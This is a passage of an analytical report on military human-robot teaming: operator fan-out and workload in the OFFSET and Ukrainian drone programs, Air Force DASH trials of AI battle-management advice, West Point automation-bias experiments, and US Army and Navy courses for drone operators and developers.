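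If one 15-second order sets 20 robots to work, the commander spends an average of 0.75 seconds on each robot. With 60 seconds of neglect time, fan-out is then 60/0.75 + 1 = 81. If the commander has to choose and instruct the robots one by one, at 15 seconds each, fan-out drops to 60/15 + 1 = 5.

One commander at Fort Campbell recalled feeling "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to choose the robots. It did not distinguish between real and simulated drones when assigning them, and a real drone launched by mistake could have endangered the safety crew. The commander therefore had to choose each robot individually and had no attention left for the wider mission.

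Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from their heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and surrounding noise. An algorithm developed in earlier laboratory research combined these measurements into a score, and 60 or more counted as overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates (3.1%) reached that level. Four of those shifts used only simulated robots because rain forced the team to work in a hotel conference room.

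Some periods were much harder than average. On November 16 the team launched as many robots as it could in front of visitors, and during those 35 minutes the commander was overloaded in 16.2% of the estimates, compared with 4.7% for the rest of the shift. The longest unbroken overload of the exercise, 4 minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day because the communications network kept failing while the commander struggled to give orders to 30 simulated robots, a third as many as the day before.

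The 3.1% is also a rough figure. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers could not measure visual workload and substituted an average from a model of one person supervising a single drone. This is a serious gap because the job is largely visual. The noise meter malfunctioned on every shift, and stress appears to have inflated the estimates of physical workload.

A bigger problem is that both commanders had helped develop the system and had been on the project since 2017. When the display failed to show an order on November 17, the commander repaired it during the shift. An operator who had not helped develop the software would have had to call someone or carry on without the display.

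Neither commander worked alone. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety hazards and passed on instructions. Taranta's team settled on five roles, including a "swarm health engineer" who diagnosed faulty robots and a commander who planned the mission but left the controls to the operator. They divided the work this way partly because one person could handle each role without being overloaded.

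The robots' recognition task was also easy, because they read printed coded tags that stood for enemies, civilians and bombs instead of picking out people and vehicles. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system with more recognition errors might increase the commander's workload. Their emphatic yes to their title's question is fair for an expert with a support team in a prepared exercise, but a battalion can't use it to decide how many robots to give an ordinary soldier.

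### One-to-many control in Ukraine

The clearest wartime example of one person regularly supervising several robots is a cargo drone system described in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (November 2026). The operator marks an area on a map, and software calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly to the area without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control only in the last few minutes of each flight.

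Besides preventing collisions, taking off in turn probably reduces the time drones spend waiting for their operator. If each delivery needed three minutes of manual flying and five drones arrived together, the fifth would have to wait 12 minutes, which its battery might not allow. If they arrived at least three minutes apart, none would have to wait.

The ministry says that the Da Vinci Wolves, an assault battalion, were among the first to use the system systematically, and that their cargo deliveries doubled within a month. The system is in routine use in at least that battalion, and the ministry is working to extend it to others. But the ministry does not give the number of drones per operator, and deliveries could also have risen because the battalion had more drones or better weather. The ministry is also promoting the technology, so its figure is better evidence that the system works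 in combat than of how much labor it saves.

*One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reported in August that the Ukrainian unit Lasar's Group had put a single operator in control of a whole attack-drone raid to save manpower. Five bombers per pilot would be a large saving for a country short of soldiers, though it is far below OFFSET's 174. One unit's arrangement does not show that the practice is common.

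Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls "swarm" one of the most overused words of the war and notes that people routinely apply it to large Russian attacks with Shahed long-range drones. Each drone in such an attack may follow its own flight plan, with nobody supervising them as a group. Neither these attacks nor the remotely steered one near Lyptsi shows that one person can supervise many robots.

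### Does more autonomy solve the problem?

Better software should let one person supervise more robots, because it lengthens neglect time and each robot then needs less attention. If neglect time in the earlier example rises from 60 seconds to 600 and nothing else changes, fan-out rises from 5 to 41.

The assumption that nothing else changes is weak. An operator who has not looked at a robot for ten minutes may take a while to notice that it needs help, and longer to work out where it is and what it was doing. Suppose noticing takes 60 seconds and the intervention now takes 45 seconds instead of 15. Fan-out is then 600/(45 + 60) + 1, or about 6.7, so the operator can supervise only one or two more robots even though each is ten times as independent.

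The operator in this example has lost situation awareness, which means seeing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Cummings and Mitchell measured the effect with 12 people, nine of whom were active-duty officers or in officer training. None had flown drones operationally. Each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defenses in two 30-minute sessions. One session had seven events that required a change of plan, and the other had 13.

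The researchers gave three people each of four kinds of software support:

- a table of times and targets;
- the same information as a color-coded timeline;
- the timeline, plus warnings of busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them;
- the timeline, with the computer arming and firing by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

Lost awareness caused most of the waiting. The researchers attributed waiting to lost awareness whenever a drone needed attention and the operator was doing nothing, for instance after forgetting to fire and leaving the drone to circle. This kind of waiting averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queues. It made up 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

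Accounting for the time drones spent waiting for the operator reduced the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one person can control. The reduction was 36% with the most automated version and as much as 67% with the others. Automation helped, but operators still failed to notice some of the drones that needed their attention.

More help from the software did not always improve supervision. People who received warnings and suggestions became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones, so several difficult problems piled up late in the session. In the harder session, they lost significantly more time to poor awareness than people using the most automated version, but across both sessions the level of automation had no statistically significant effect. Only three people used each version, so the ranking of the four versions could easily change in a larger study.

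The experiment also provides little evidence about long inactivity, because something went wrong every few minutes. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier research showing that awareness can fall when operators have too little to do, through boredom and complacency, as well as when they have too much. OFFSET does not fill this gap, since none of its workload estimates were low enough to count as underload. Attention plausibly suffers more during a night spent watching a naval drone cross empty water than in a busy half-hour, but neither study resembles such a night, so they cannot show by how much.

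The timing of the operator's work may matter as much as the amount. In Ukraine's cargo system, the operator knows roughly when each drone will arrive and can study the landing site beforehand. If a drone fails halfway, the operator gets no warning and may be landing another one at the time.

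## Does AI advice improve operators' decisions?

When a robot's operator has to make a decision, software may already have a recommendation, such as which vehicle to attack or which drone to send. The advice helps if it is right more often than the operator would have been, or equally often but sooner. It does harm if the operator accepts bad advice or loses time checking good advice. To find out which happens, researchers need to compare people alone, software alone, and people using the software. The best-known American tests mostly report the first two.

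### Faster plans with mistakes in them

The US Air Force has tested AI decision support with serving personnel in a series of short experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Many participants were battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a screen. Like robot operators, they have to judge recommendations from software that other people wrote, although they do not steer robots. The developers worked beside them and changed the tools in response to their comments, which is help that few operators get in the field.

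The first experiment, in April 2025, came closest to measuring teamwork. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that battle managers worked through a simulated combat scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with new software that suggested actions, from attacking a target to rescuing or resupplying someone. With the software, teams made decisions seven times faster on average. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as people did alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate.

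However, everyone used the software second, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Giving half the crews the software first would have separated the two effects. Henley also compares the software's errors with people's, but gives no error rate for people using the software.

The second experiment, in July 2025, was about choosing the best available weapon for a target. The U.S. Department of War's own account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), reports that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, and describes the software's accuracy as on par with that of people.

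At about 300 solutions per problem, a person who spent 30 seconds checking each one would need 50 hours to check a single vendor's 6,000 solutions. The Air Force reported that 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid and that a single adjustment would have raised this above 90%. At 70%, 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would be wrong. A crew usually needs only one good solution, so whether the software ranks a good one first matters much more than the total.

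Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind DASH, was more cautious about the same experiment. He said the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the software was 400 times as fast as staff per plan. But he added that not all of its plans would have worked. He gave the example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, of the software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

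Operators can easily miss a mistake like this because every line of the plan looks correct. The aircraft may be in range, the weapon powerful enough and the target real. To reject the plan, the operator has to think of the weather, which the plan leaves out. A battle manager would probably check the forecast when choosing a weapon from scratch, but might not when approving a finished plan.

The general's account is compatible with the official claim about accuracy, because people also make mistakes under time pressure. But even if the error rates are equal, the operator's job is harder with AI. Staff who receive ten plans have to work out why each weapon was chosen, which they would already know if they had written three plans themselves. The general blamed the errors partly on developers having two weeks to build the tools, and expected later versions to do better.

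### The best software against ordinary crews

In the third experiment, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel had to solve problems such as planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting warship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48% of which were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's courses of action met that standard.

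The Air Force judged the plans itself, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. It had also designed the problems and is developing tools of this kind for its own use. Neither account identifies the judges, gives their criteria or states whether they knew which plans came from software. If they did know, their opinion of AI could have raised or lowered the scores. The judges also rated plans "viable" without seeing them carried out against a real enemy.

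Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, listed several reasons for caution about the comparison. The organizers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant, an airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of material beforehand, including tables of how well different missiles and jammers worked. People forgot or misremembered much of it, while the software retained all of it. Some of the 97% also reflects work done before the test by the company behind the best tool, which cleaned up the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use.

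The comparison also sets the best of several tools against typical human output. It would be fairer to compare the average tool with typical crews, or the best tool with the best crew.

In the general's example, cloud led the software to make a mistake in July, but the September simulation did not fully include weather. Staff added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97% is therefore weak evidence that developers had fixed this kind of mistake.

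Even so, a gap of 49 percentage points is large. Well-prepared software can plausibly beat a stressed crew at combining many written facts about an unfamiliar problem. But Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

### What happens when the two work together?

A high score for software alone does not show how well a crew would do with it. Suppose the software produces 100 plans, of which 97 are good. A reviewer catches two of the three bad plans but also rejects five good ones. This leaves 92 good plans and one bad one. The share of good plans rises from 97% to about 99%, but the crew loses five usable plans and the reviewer has to spend time checking all 100.

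Now suppose that only 70 plans are good. A reviewer of similar ability catches 20 of the 30 bad plans and rejects four good ones, leaving 66 good plans and 10 bad ones. The share of good plans rises from 70% to 87%, a much larger gain than with the stronger tool.

These results depend on how well people spot bad plans, which the September scores do not measure. People whose own plans fail half the time may be poor reviewers, or they may be much better at finding faults in a plan than at writing one.

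First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant who began as a skeptic, told Henley that some of the software's output was about an "80% solution" and a good starting point. If crews normally finish the software's drafts, the quality of the finished plans would be the most useful measure of the advice. Henley also reports that operators' trust in the tools rose during the experiment, which is good only if that trust matched the tools' reliability.

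The experiments of 2026 have so far provided more evidence about speed than about accuracy. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes a larger experiment in May that linked tools for three planning steps. A captain said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, and could complete five or six with the software. By then, the team also had a week's practice. Ohlund said afterwards, in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), that analysis was still under way and that early trends showed faster decisions and more options.

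*DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that researchers collected data on workload at another DASH experiment, which a photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) dates to July. The researchers' lead said that good software can free up an operator's attention, but Edwards gives no figures for the quality of the decisions.

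### Who follows wrong advice?

Survey experiments measure how often advice changes a person's mind for the worse, which DASH did not measure. The method used at West Point comes from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the earlier nine-country survey, which covered Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States.

Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or enemy. They first did five practice rounds with no time limit, and learned after each whether they were right. They then did ten test rounds, five easier and five harder, with 7 or 10 seconds to answer and parts of the aircraft obscured. After most answers, they received advice that the researchers attributed at random to a human analyst or an AI, either extensively tested or still in testing. Participants could then keep or change their answer.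 In a ninth of the rounds, on average, they received no advice and their first answer stood.

The advice was right or wrong at random, like a coin toss, so the experiment can show who follows bad advice but not whether good advice improves decisions.

Horowitz and Kahn found that reliance on AI rose and then fell as people's AI background increased, measured by a score that combines knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. People with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25% for people with some background, then fell to 16% for those with the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

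The pattern is plausible, but the differences are modest. Few respondents scored near the upper end, and three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures also count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they measure reliance rather than automation bias.

People who were less skilled at the task changed their answers more often after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate by less than 2 percentage points.

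Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with the West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. For the main comparison, they used only the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants in those rounds could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials (20 of 516), compared with 9.0% (143 of 1,592) for civilians.

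After adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues report rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. These are higher than the earlier figures mainly because they cover only trials in which the AI was wrong. The earlier figures also count trials with correct advice, in which nobody could make this mistake. About half the advice was wrong, so leaving out the trials with correct advice roughly doubles the rates. For example, 20 mistakes in 258 trials is 7.8%.

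In the adjusted model, cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 60% lower than civilians'. The estimate is imprecise because cadets made only 20 mistakes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 81% lower.

### Why did the cadets do better?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Cadets' views of AI fit this explanation. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is generally more accurate than humans, while civilians clearly tended to agree. Yet cadets were also more enthusiastic about AI's benefits, so their caution was not a general dislike of the technology.

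However, measured AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice once the model accounted for the other differences. This weakens the case that knowing about AI protected the cadets, but it doesn't refute the pattern in the nine-country study. The West Point model tested for a steady rise or fall with AI background, and a rise followed by a fall can appear as no effect in such a model.

Skill may partly explain the difference. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and civilians 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers. Civilians who could not identify the aircraft had little reason to prefer their own guess to the AI's. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, which did not predict the error either, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill.

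The samples differ in other ways. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, for which they received a small amount of course credit. The researchers also surveyed the cadets in 2025, three years after the civilians, when many people had already seen chatbots make plausible mistakes. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task had not changed and that the public's knowledge of AI had probably not changed enough to matter. The first point is sound, but the second is an assumption that they could have tested by surveying civilians again in 2025.

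The cadets were also not yet working operators and had no experience with that AI. They looked only at still pictures for a few seconds, with no lives at stake. The experiment did not test whether people overlook things that the software fails to flag.

Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and recommend repeating the study with sergeants, officers later in their careers and other services. They cite a 2024 study of cadets' attitudes by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, and a 2025 conjoint experiment by Lushenko in the US military. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between imaginary options whose features vary at random, which reveals the features they care about. Kahn and colleagues summarize this work as showing that some military respondents trust AI in theory but hold conservative views about how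 to use and oversee it. An officer with such views could still accept a wrong label during a long night shift.

### Who rejects correct advice?

The trial counts in the West Point results suggest that two apparent findings are unreliable: that people rejected correct advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice, and that cadets were no better than civilians at avoiding this mistake. Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion, the rejection of correct advice, in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the civilians'.

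The researchers define following advice as switching to the recommended answer, which is a problem when the cadet and the AI agree from the start. If a cadet correctly answers "enemy" and keeps that answer after the AI also answers "enemy", this could count as rejecting correct advice because the cadet did not switch.

Kahn and colleagues say they analyzed only trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but their totals are about twice as large as that selection should leave. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, or 1,180 in total. Four of the nine kinds of round had AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have included it, and the analysis has 516. Random advice on a two-way question should contradict the first answer about half the time, however skilled the cadets are, so the selection would leave only about 260. The civilian total is also about twice what it should be.

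The aversion count supports the same conclusion. If half the advice was correct, cadets received correct advice in about 258 trials, and the researchers counted aversion in 229 of them, or 89%. Cadets who did well in practice are unlikely to have rejected correct advice that often, and most had probably already given the right answer.

The table shows estimates of how often people rejected correct advice, assuming that half the advice was correct and that their first answers were as accurate as in practice.

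| Easier trials with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| AI was correct | 258 | 796 |
| AI was correct and so was the first answer | 199 | 414 |
| AI was correct but the first answer was wrong | 59 | 382 |
| Person then switched to the correct answer | 29 | 78 |
| Person kept the wrong answer | 30 (51% of 59) | 304 (80% of 382) |

These estimates are rough, especially for cadets. If the AI was correct in ten more or ten fewer of their trials, the 51% could be from 37% to 67%. Time pressure probably made cadets less accurate than in practice, which would raise the 51%. Still, the true rate of rejection may well be higher than the published 44 to 45%, and cadets may have been better than civilians at accepting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues could settle the question by publishing separate results for people whose first answers were right and people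 whose first answers were wrong.

The figures for wrong advice have the same problem, because the AI could not mislead people who had already answered wrongly. Among people who first answered correctly, wrong advice would have changed the minds of about 10% of cadets and 35% of civilians under the table's assumptions. The cadets therefore still did better after the correction, and their advantage may be larger than reported.

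Kahn and colleagues give overall switching rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians in one part of their study, and 6.5% and 11.6% in another, without explaining the difference. Cadets switch less often in both sets.

A person who keeps a wrong answer after seeing AI advice may also be confident in that answer rather than distrustful of AI, as the researchers acknowledge. The War Zone describes a clearer case of aversion outside the survey, from older DARPA tests in which a serving fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. This single case does not show how common aversion is. Both over-reliance on AI and aversion to it can cause deaths, as the Patriot missile accidents of 2003 and the USS Vincennes's destruction of an airliner in 1988 showed.

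### Remedies

A general warning to distrust the software would probably make operators reject more advice, both wrong and correct. A good remedy has to help them tell the two apart. Horowitz and Kahn found some sign that knowledge of AI does this. Among people who had done poorly during practice, the share of changes that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

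Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which suggests that the most effective software designs encourage people to think critically about the output and check it independently. Explaining the output helps less reliably, because explanations that are too simple or demand too much effort can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

Having operators make their own judgment before they see the advice can encourage independent checking. Suppose an operator identifies aircraft correctly 77% of the time, the software is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They agree in about 72% of cases, and 97% of those shared answers are right. If the operator always accepts the software's answer in the other 28%, overall accuracy is 90%, the same as the software alone. But if the operator takes a second look, perhaps with another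 sensor, and settles 90% of the disagreements correctly, overall accuracy rises to about 95%.

Operators who make their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice can look again where the two disagree. This helps much less when the same thing fools both the operator and the AI, such as a good decoy or a picture taken through smoke. The benefit for military operators is also uncertain, because everyone in the two aircraft experiments answered before seeing any advice, and there was no comparison group that saw the advice first.

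Displaying the software's confidence could help operators decide when to check its advice, if the number is accurate. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an older test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program performed well in perfect conditions, but after a subtle change its accuracy fell to about 25%, while it estimated its own accuracy at 90%. An operator who saw that estimate would have had little reason to check the program's results, even though most of them were wrong. Outside the tested conditions, a plain warning such as "not tested in snow" would be more useful than a percentage.

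Operators still need to check the advice of more accurate software, and may find it harder to do so. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If a tool is right 97% of the time, an operator has about a 40% chance of reviewing 30 plans without seeing a bad one. After such a run, the operator needs discipline to examine the next plan as closely as the first.

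Judging first also takes time. Crews in the third DASH experiment needed about 19 minutes to produce their own plans, so requiring this before every consultation would lose most of the time the software saves. It would be quicker for battle managers to write down two or three conditions that any plan must meet before they look at the software's list. One who had written "must work through cloud" would have had a good chance of noticing that the infrared weapon did not meet that condition.

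## What are operators taught, and what are developers taught?

Operators learn the technical facts they need in courses or from experience. For example, a battle manager has to know that cloud can block an infrared sensor's view in order to write down "must work through cloud". American courses teach operators a great deal about aircraft, radios, batteries and weather, but public descriptions of those courses contain much less about how the onboard AI can fail. Developers study the AI itself, usually at a university or a company, and may never learn to plan a flight. The best public evidence comes from American courses, most of them less than two years old, so it is too early to know how well their graduates do in the field.

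### Drone specialists

The US Army's main job for new drone operators is the 15X, or tactical unmanned aircraft system specialist. In August, *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school* (Nieberg, 2026) reported that the course at Fort Huachuca, Arizona, takes 15 weeks and had produced more than 250 graduates. Colonel Michael Gourgues, whose brigade runs the course, expected that number to reach 770 by the end of the year. The Army wants 2,000 to 3,000 of these specialists in total.

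About two-thirds of the first wave are new recruits, and the rest are soldiers moving from other jobs. Aviation Today's *15X Tactical Unmanned Aircraft System (TUAS) Specialist* is a recruiting advertisement for people aged 17 to 34 who have a high school diploma or equivalent and are eligible for a secret clearance. It seems to list the training as 22 weeks rather than 15, possibly because it describes a different version of the course.

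These soldiers assemble, repair and fly drones of every size the Army's ground units use. The Army used to have separate jobs for operators and repairers. Larger aircraft such as the Shadow, now retired, required that division, but one soldier can fly and maintain most small drones (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Students fly by day and night, in woods and desert, and against soldiers playing the enemy.

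They also have to work with many different drones, which Gourgues compares to being handed 30 different weapons instead of one rifle. His instructors adjust the course for every class and want graduates to be able to learn a new drone within hours. When the instructors see something new online, such as a drone controlled through a fiber-optic cable, they can get one to students within a week or two.

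The course gives priority to the largest drones. These fly in the same airspace as jets and helicopters, so their operators need to understand air traffic control, weather and flight rules. Gourgues says that a 15X, unlike other soldiers who fly small drones, can advise a commander on how best to use them.

### Special operations courses

The Army's special operations school separates operators from integrators more clearly. Its Robotic and Unmanned Systems Integration Course (RUSIC) trains operators, despite the name. Task & Purpose's *The Army is planning for a new robotics technician MOS* describes students learning to fly and build drones, manage batteries and payloads, and deal with jamming and enemy countermeasures. The school's Robotics and Technology Integrators Course (RTIC) lasts 18 weeks. According to Wasickanin, it covers telecommunications, systems administration, sensor processing,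 and AI and machine learning, and it ends with two weeks of building robots and using them against an opposing force that is free to act as it likes.

In October the school also graduated the first members of a new career field, the 390A robotics technician. They are warrant officers, technical specialists who rank between enlisted soldiers and commissioned officers. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators* that ten of them completed a 19-week course after a selection process that included interviews, a psychological assessment and a test of basic coding, software and robotics. One graduate with nearly two decades of drone experience had doubted that he would be accepted.

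An earlier call for applicants, reproduced in Soldier Systems' *US Army Opens Recruiting for Robotics Warrant Officer MOS*, was open only to people already serving in special operations units. Enlisted soldiers of any rank and specialty could apply, even if they had not qualified for the Special Forces.

Slayton (2026), in *Hundreds of soldiers transfer to newly created jobs in robotics and space*, reports that the students finish by designing, 3D-printing and coding a new robot in field conditions. They also build drones from scratch that can navigate without GPS or a radio link. These drones navigate mainly by AI and machine learning, according to Fletcher (2026), in *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare*. A technician who writes a robot's navigation code is its developer, but is an integrator when working with a vendor's drone whose AI model the unit cannot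 open.

### AI officers and Navy specialists

Some of the Army's own AI developers will come from another new career field. The U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (2025) announced the 49B specialty for officers who build, deploy and maintain AI systems, including those used in robots. Serving officers transfer into it and receive graduate-level training. Applicants with advanced degrees in related subjects have an advantage. The announcement does not give the length of the training.

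In 2024 the U.S. Navy created a single enlisted job, or "rating", called robotics warfare specialist, for people who operate, maintain and manage its robots in the air, on land, and on and under the water. It first filled the rating with sailors who already worked with uncrewed vehicles. Recruits were to start at the Navy's school for electronics technicians and then take a specialist course, according to the U.S. Navy's *Establishment of Robotics Warfare Specialist Rating Fact Sheet* (2024). The Navy expected to have a dedicated robotics school ready by fiscal 2026. Applicants need scores totaling at least 222 on one of several sets of four aptitude tests, such as arithmetic, mathematics, electronics and general science.

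| Route | Length | Entry requirement | Main content | What graduates can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army 15X drone specialist | 15 weeks | High school diploma or equivalent; eligible for a secret clearance | Assembling, repairing and flying many drones; airspace; advising commanders | Parts, payloads and flight plans |
| Special operations operator (RUSIC) | Not stated | Serving in Army special operations | Flying, building and maintaining drones; jamming | Drone parts, batteries and payloads |
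| Special operations integrator (RTIC) | 18 weeks | Serving in Army special operations; any specialty | Networks, sensors, AI and machine learning, robot design | Hardware, network connections and data formats |
| Army 390A robotics technician | 19 weeks | Serving in special operations; selection includes a coding test | Coding, AI, robot design, planning and advice | Entire robots of their own design, including the code |
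| Army 49B AI officer | Graduate-level; length not stated | Serving officer eligible to transfer; a related advanced degree helps | Building, deploying and maintaining AI systems | Data, models and software of systems the Army controls |
| Navy robotics warfare specialist | Electronics school plus a specialist course; length not stated | Aptitude scores, citizenship and a security clearance | Operating and repairing robots; networks; mission planning | Configuration, updates, networks and autonomy settings |

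The last column is an inference from what each course or job involves, and a soldier who is able to change something may still need permission. The course lengths are hard to compare because the 15X course may begin with a recruit who has never flown anything, while the 390A course gives experienced people further training.

### What separates the two kinds of training?

Suppose recognition software keeps labeling trucks as tanks at dusk. An operator's training covers the immediate response, which is to notice the pattern, report the vehicles as unconfirmed, and write down when and where it happened. If the cause is a problem with the drone, such as a dirty lens or a loose camera, a 15X should be able to find and fix it.

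Developers learn to improve the next version of the system, starting with the data. Someone has to collect video shot at dusk, label each truck and tank in it, and decide what to do with frames on which the labelers disagree. The developer then sets aside some frames only for testing. Consecutive frames from one flight look almost identical, so choosing test frames at random puts near-copies of the training frames into the test, and the model can score well just by memorizing them. Developers learn to set aside whole flights or locations instead.

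They also learn to judge how reliable a test score is. A model that labels 19 of 20 dusk pictures correctly scores 95%, but with so few pictures, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to almost 100%. If it labels 1,900 of 2,000 correctly, the plausible range narrows to about 94 to 96%, provided the pictures resemble what the drone will see.

When training the model, the developer makes choices that later affect operators. One is how sure the software must be before it flags a vehicle. A strict setting produces fewer false alarms but misses more tanks, and a lenient one does the reverse. The developer also has to make the new version run fast enough on the drone's small computer and check that it still works in daylight.

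Operators don't need most of this. But an operator who is told that a system is "95% accurate at dusk" should know to ask how many pictures the figure is based on and where the vendor took them.

### How much do operators learn about the AI's limits?

Public accounts of the 15X course do not show whether students learn to tell when recognition software is wrong. Nieberg's news report covers weather, airspace, repairs and fiber-optic cable, but not this skill. Gourgues says his instructors keep debating the balance of the course, including whether it needs more robotics. The report may leave out parts of the course, and instructors may well point out each drone's weaknesses as they teach it.

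Some Army operators practice with AI. The U.S. Army's *USAMPS tailors new advanced UAS operator training to meet MP-specific warfighting demands* describes an advanced course that certifies military police on two drones, one of which uses AI to navigate complicated indoor spaces. A soldier who flies that drone through enough buildings will probably learn what causes it to make navigation errors, but may not know whether the next drone has the same weakness.

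The Navy's plans were more ambitious, and more has been made public about their outcome. DefenseScoop's *Navy pulls trigger on new robotics warfare specialist rating* reported that the new specialists would be the service's experts in computer vision, AI and machine learning for uncrewed platforms. Admiral Lisa Franchetti, then head of the Navy, wanted a team that could "provide input in machine-learning feedback processes". This might mean recording which labels the software got wrong, so that developers could use those mistakes to retrain it.

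The U.S. Navy's official task list, *Robotics Warfare Specialist (RW)* (2026), updated in April, contains more than 100 tasks for the sailors who operate and maintain the robots, from configuring routers and studying the Linux operating system to 3D printing and handling small boats. None of the tasks mentions AI or machine learning, although the Navy's web page for the rating lists both among the things its sailors support.

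A few of the tasks come close. Sailors configure autonomy software, analyze log files and predict how well sensors will work. They also assess a robot's operating constraints, and the list gives terrain, depth, altitude and distance as examples. A good instructor could extend that task to cover the conditions in which the recognition software has been tested, but a sailor could complete it as written by checking only a physical limit such as water depth.

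The Army's integrators and technicians clearly study AI. There is much less evidence that ordinary operators do, even though they are usually the ones watching the screen when the software makes a mistake.

*Fort Benning trains Army leaders to integrate robotic and autonomous systems* (Murnin, 2026) describes a three-week pilot course that introduces leaders to these systems. The course began in February and is for officers from first lieutenant to major and for senior sergeants. The first week covers types of autonomous systems and ground robots. The second covers small drones and their limitations, and the effects of terrain, weather and radio interference. The third includes leadership and ethics. Each week ends with a tactical exercise in which students plan as commanders with robots attached to their unit. In the first exercise, an instructor plays an enemy who adapts to their plans.

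The course director wants graduates to understand what several kinds of robots can and cannot do. This matters because commanders set the procedures that operators follow. But Murnin wrote the article on the second day of the first pilot, so it describes a plan for the course and cannot show whether the course worked. The article also leaves unclear whether "limitations" means only problems like short batteries and bad weather, or also includes wrong labels.

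### Sailors who trained a model themselves

The clearest case of operators learning about the AI itself is an experimental course for Navy robotics specialists. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Prepares Navy Robotics Specialists for the Age of AI* describes the six-week practical course, which was developed with the Office of Naval Research. Students began by building simple circuits and ended by deploying and troubleshooting AI-assisted drones and ground vehicles. They worked with nearly a dozen robots, each chosen to suit a particular subject, such as electronics or software. The course was meant to teach what all robots have in common, so that sailors could quickly learn a new one.

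In the final competition, the sailors had a few hours to learn to operate an unfamiliar ground vehicle, steer it through a tented course and identify objects in the data it collected. They then used that data to train a machine vision model to find one of the objects in long stretches of video. The university calls this a "grey box" model, presumably because the students could see and adjust some of its workings but did not build it from scratch.

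This is a good way to learn why a model fails. If a sailor's pictures all show the object from the front, the model may miss it from behind, and the sailor will know why. A sailor given a finished product would see only that it sometimes fails.

Graduates did significantly better in the competition than a comparison group, including at training the model. This is encouraging, but the university gives no scores or numbers of participants, and does not explain how it chose the comparison group. The academy that taught the course also ran the competition, so its students had probably practiced the kind of task they would face. Most operators also need to notice when someone else's model has stopped working, which is different from getting a model to work. The researchers are still studying how much the sailors remember, and the course is not yet part of formal Navy training.

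### One thing every operator should know

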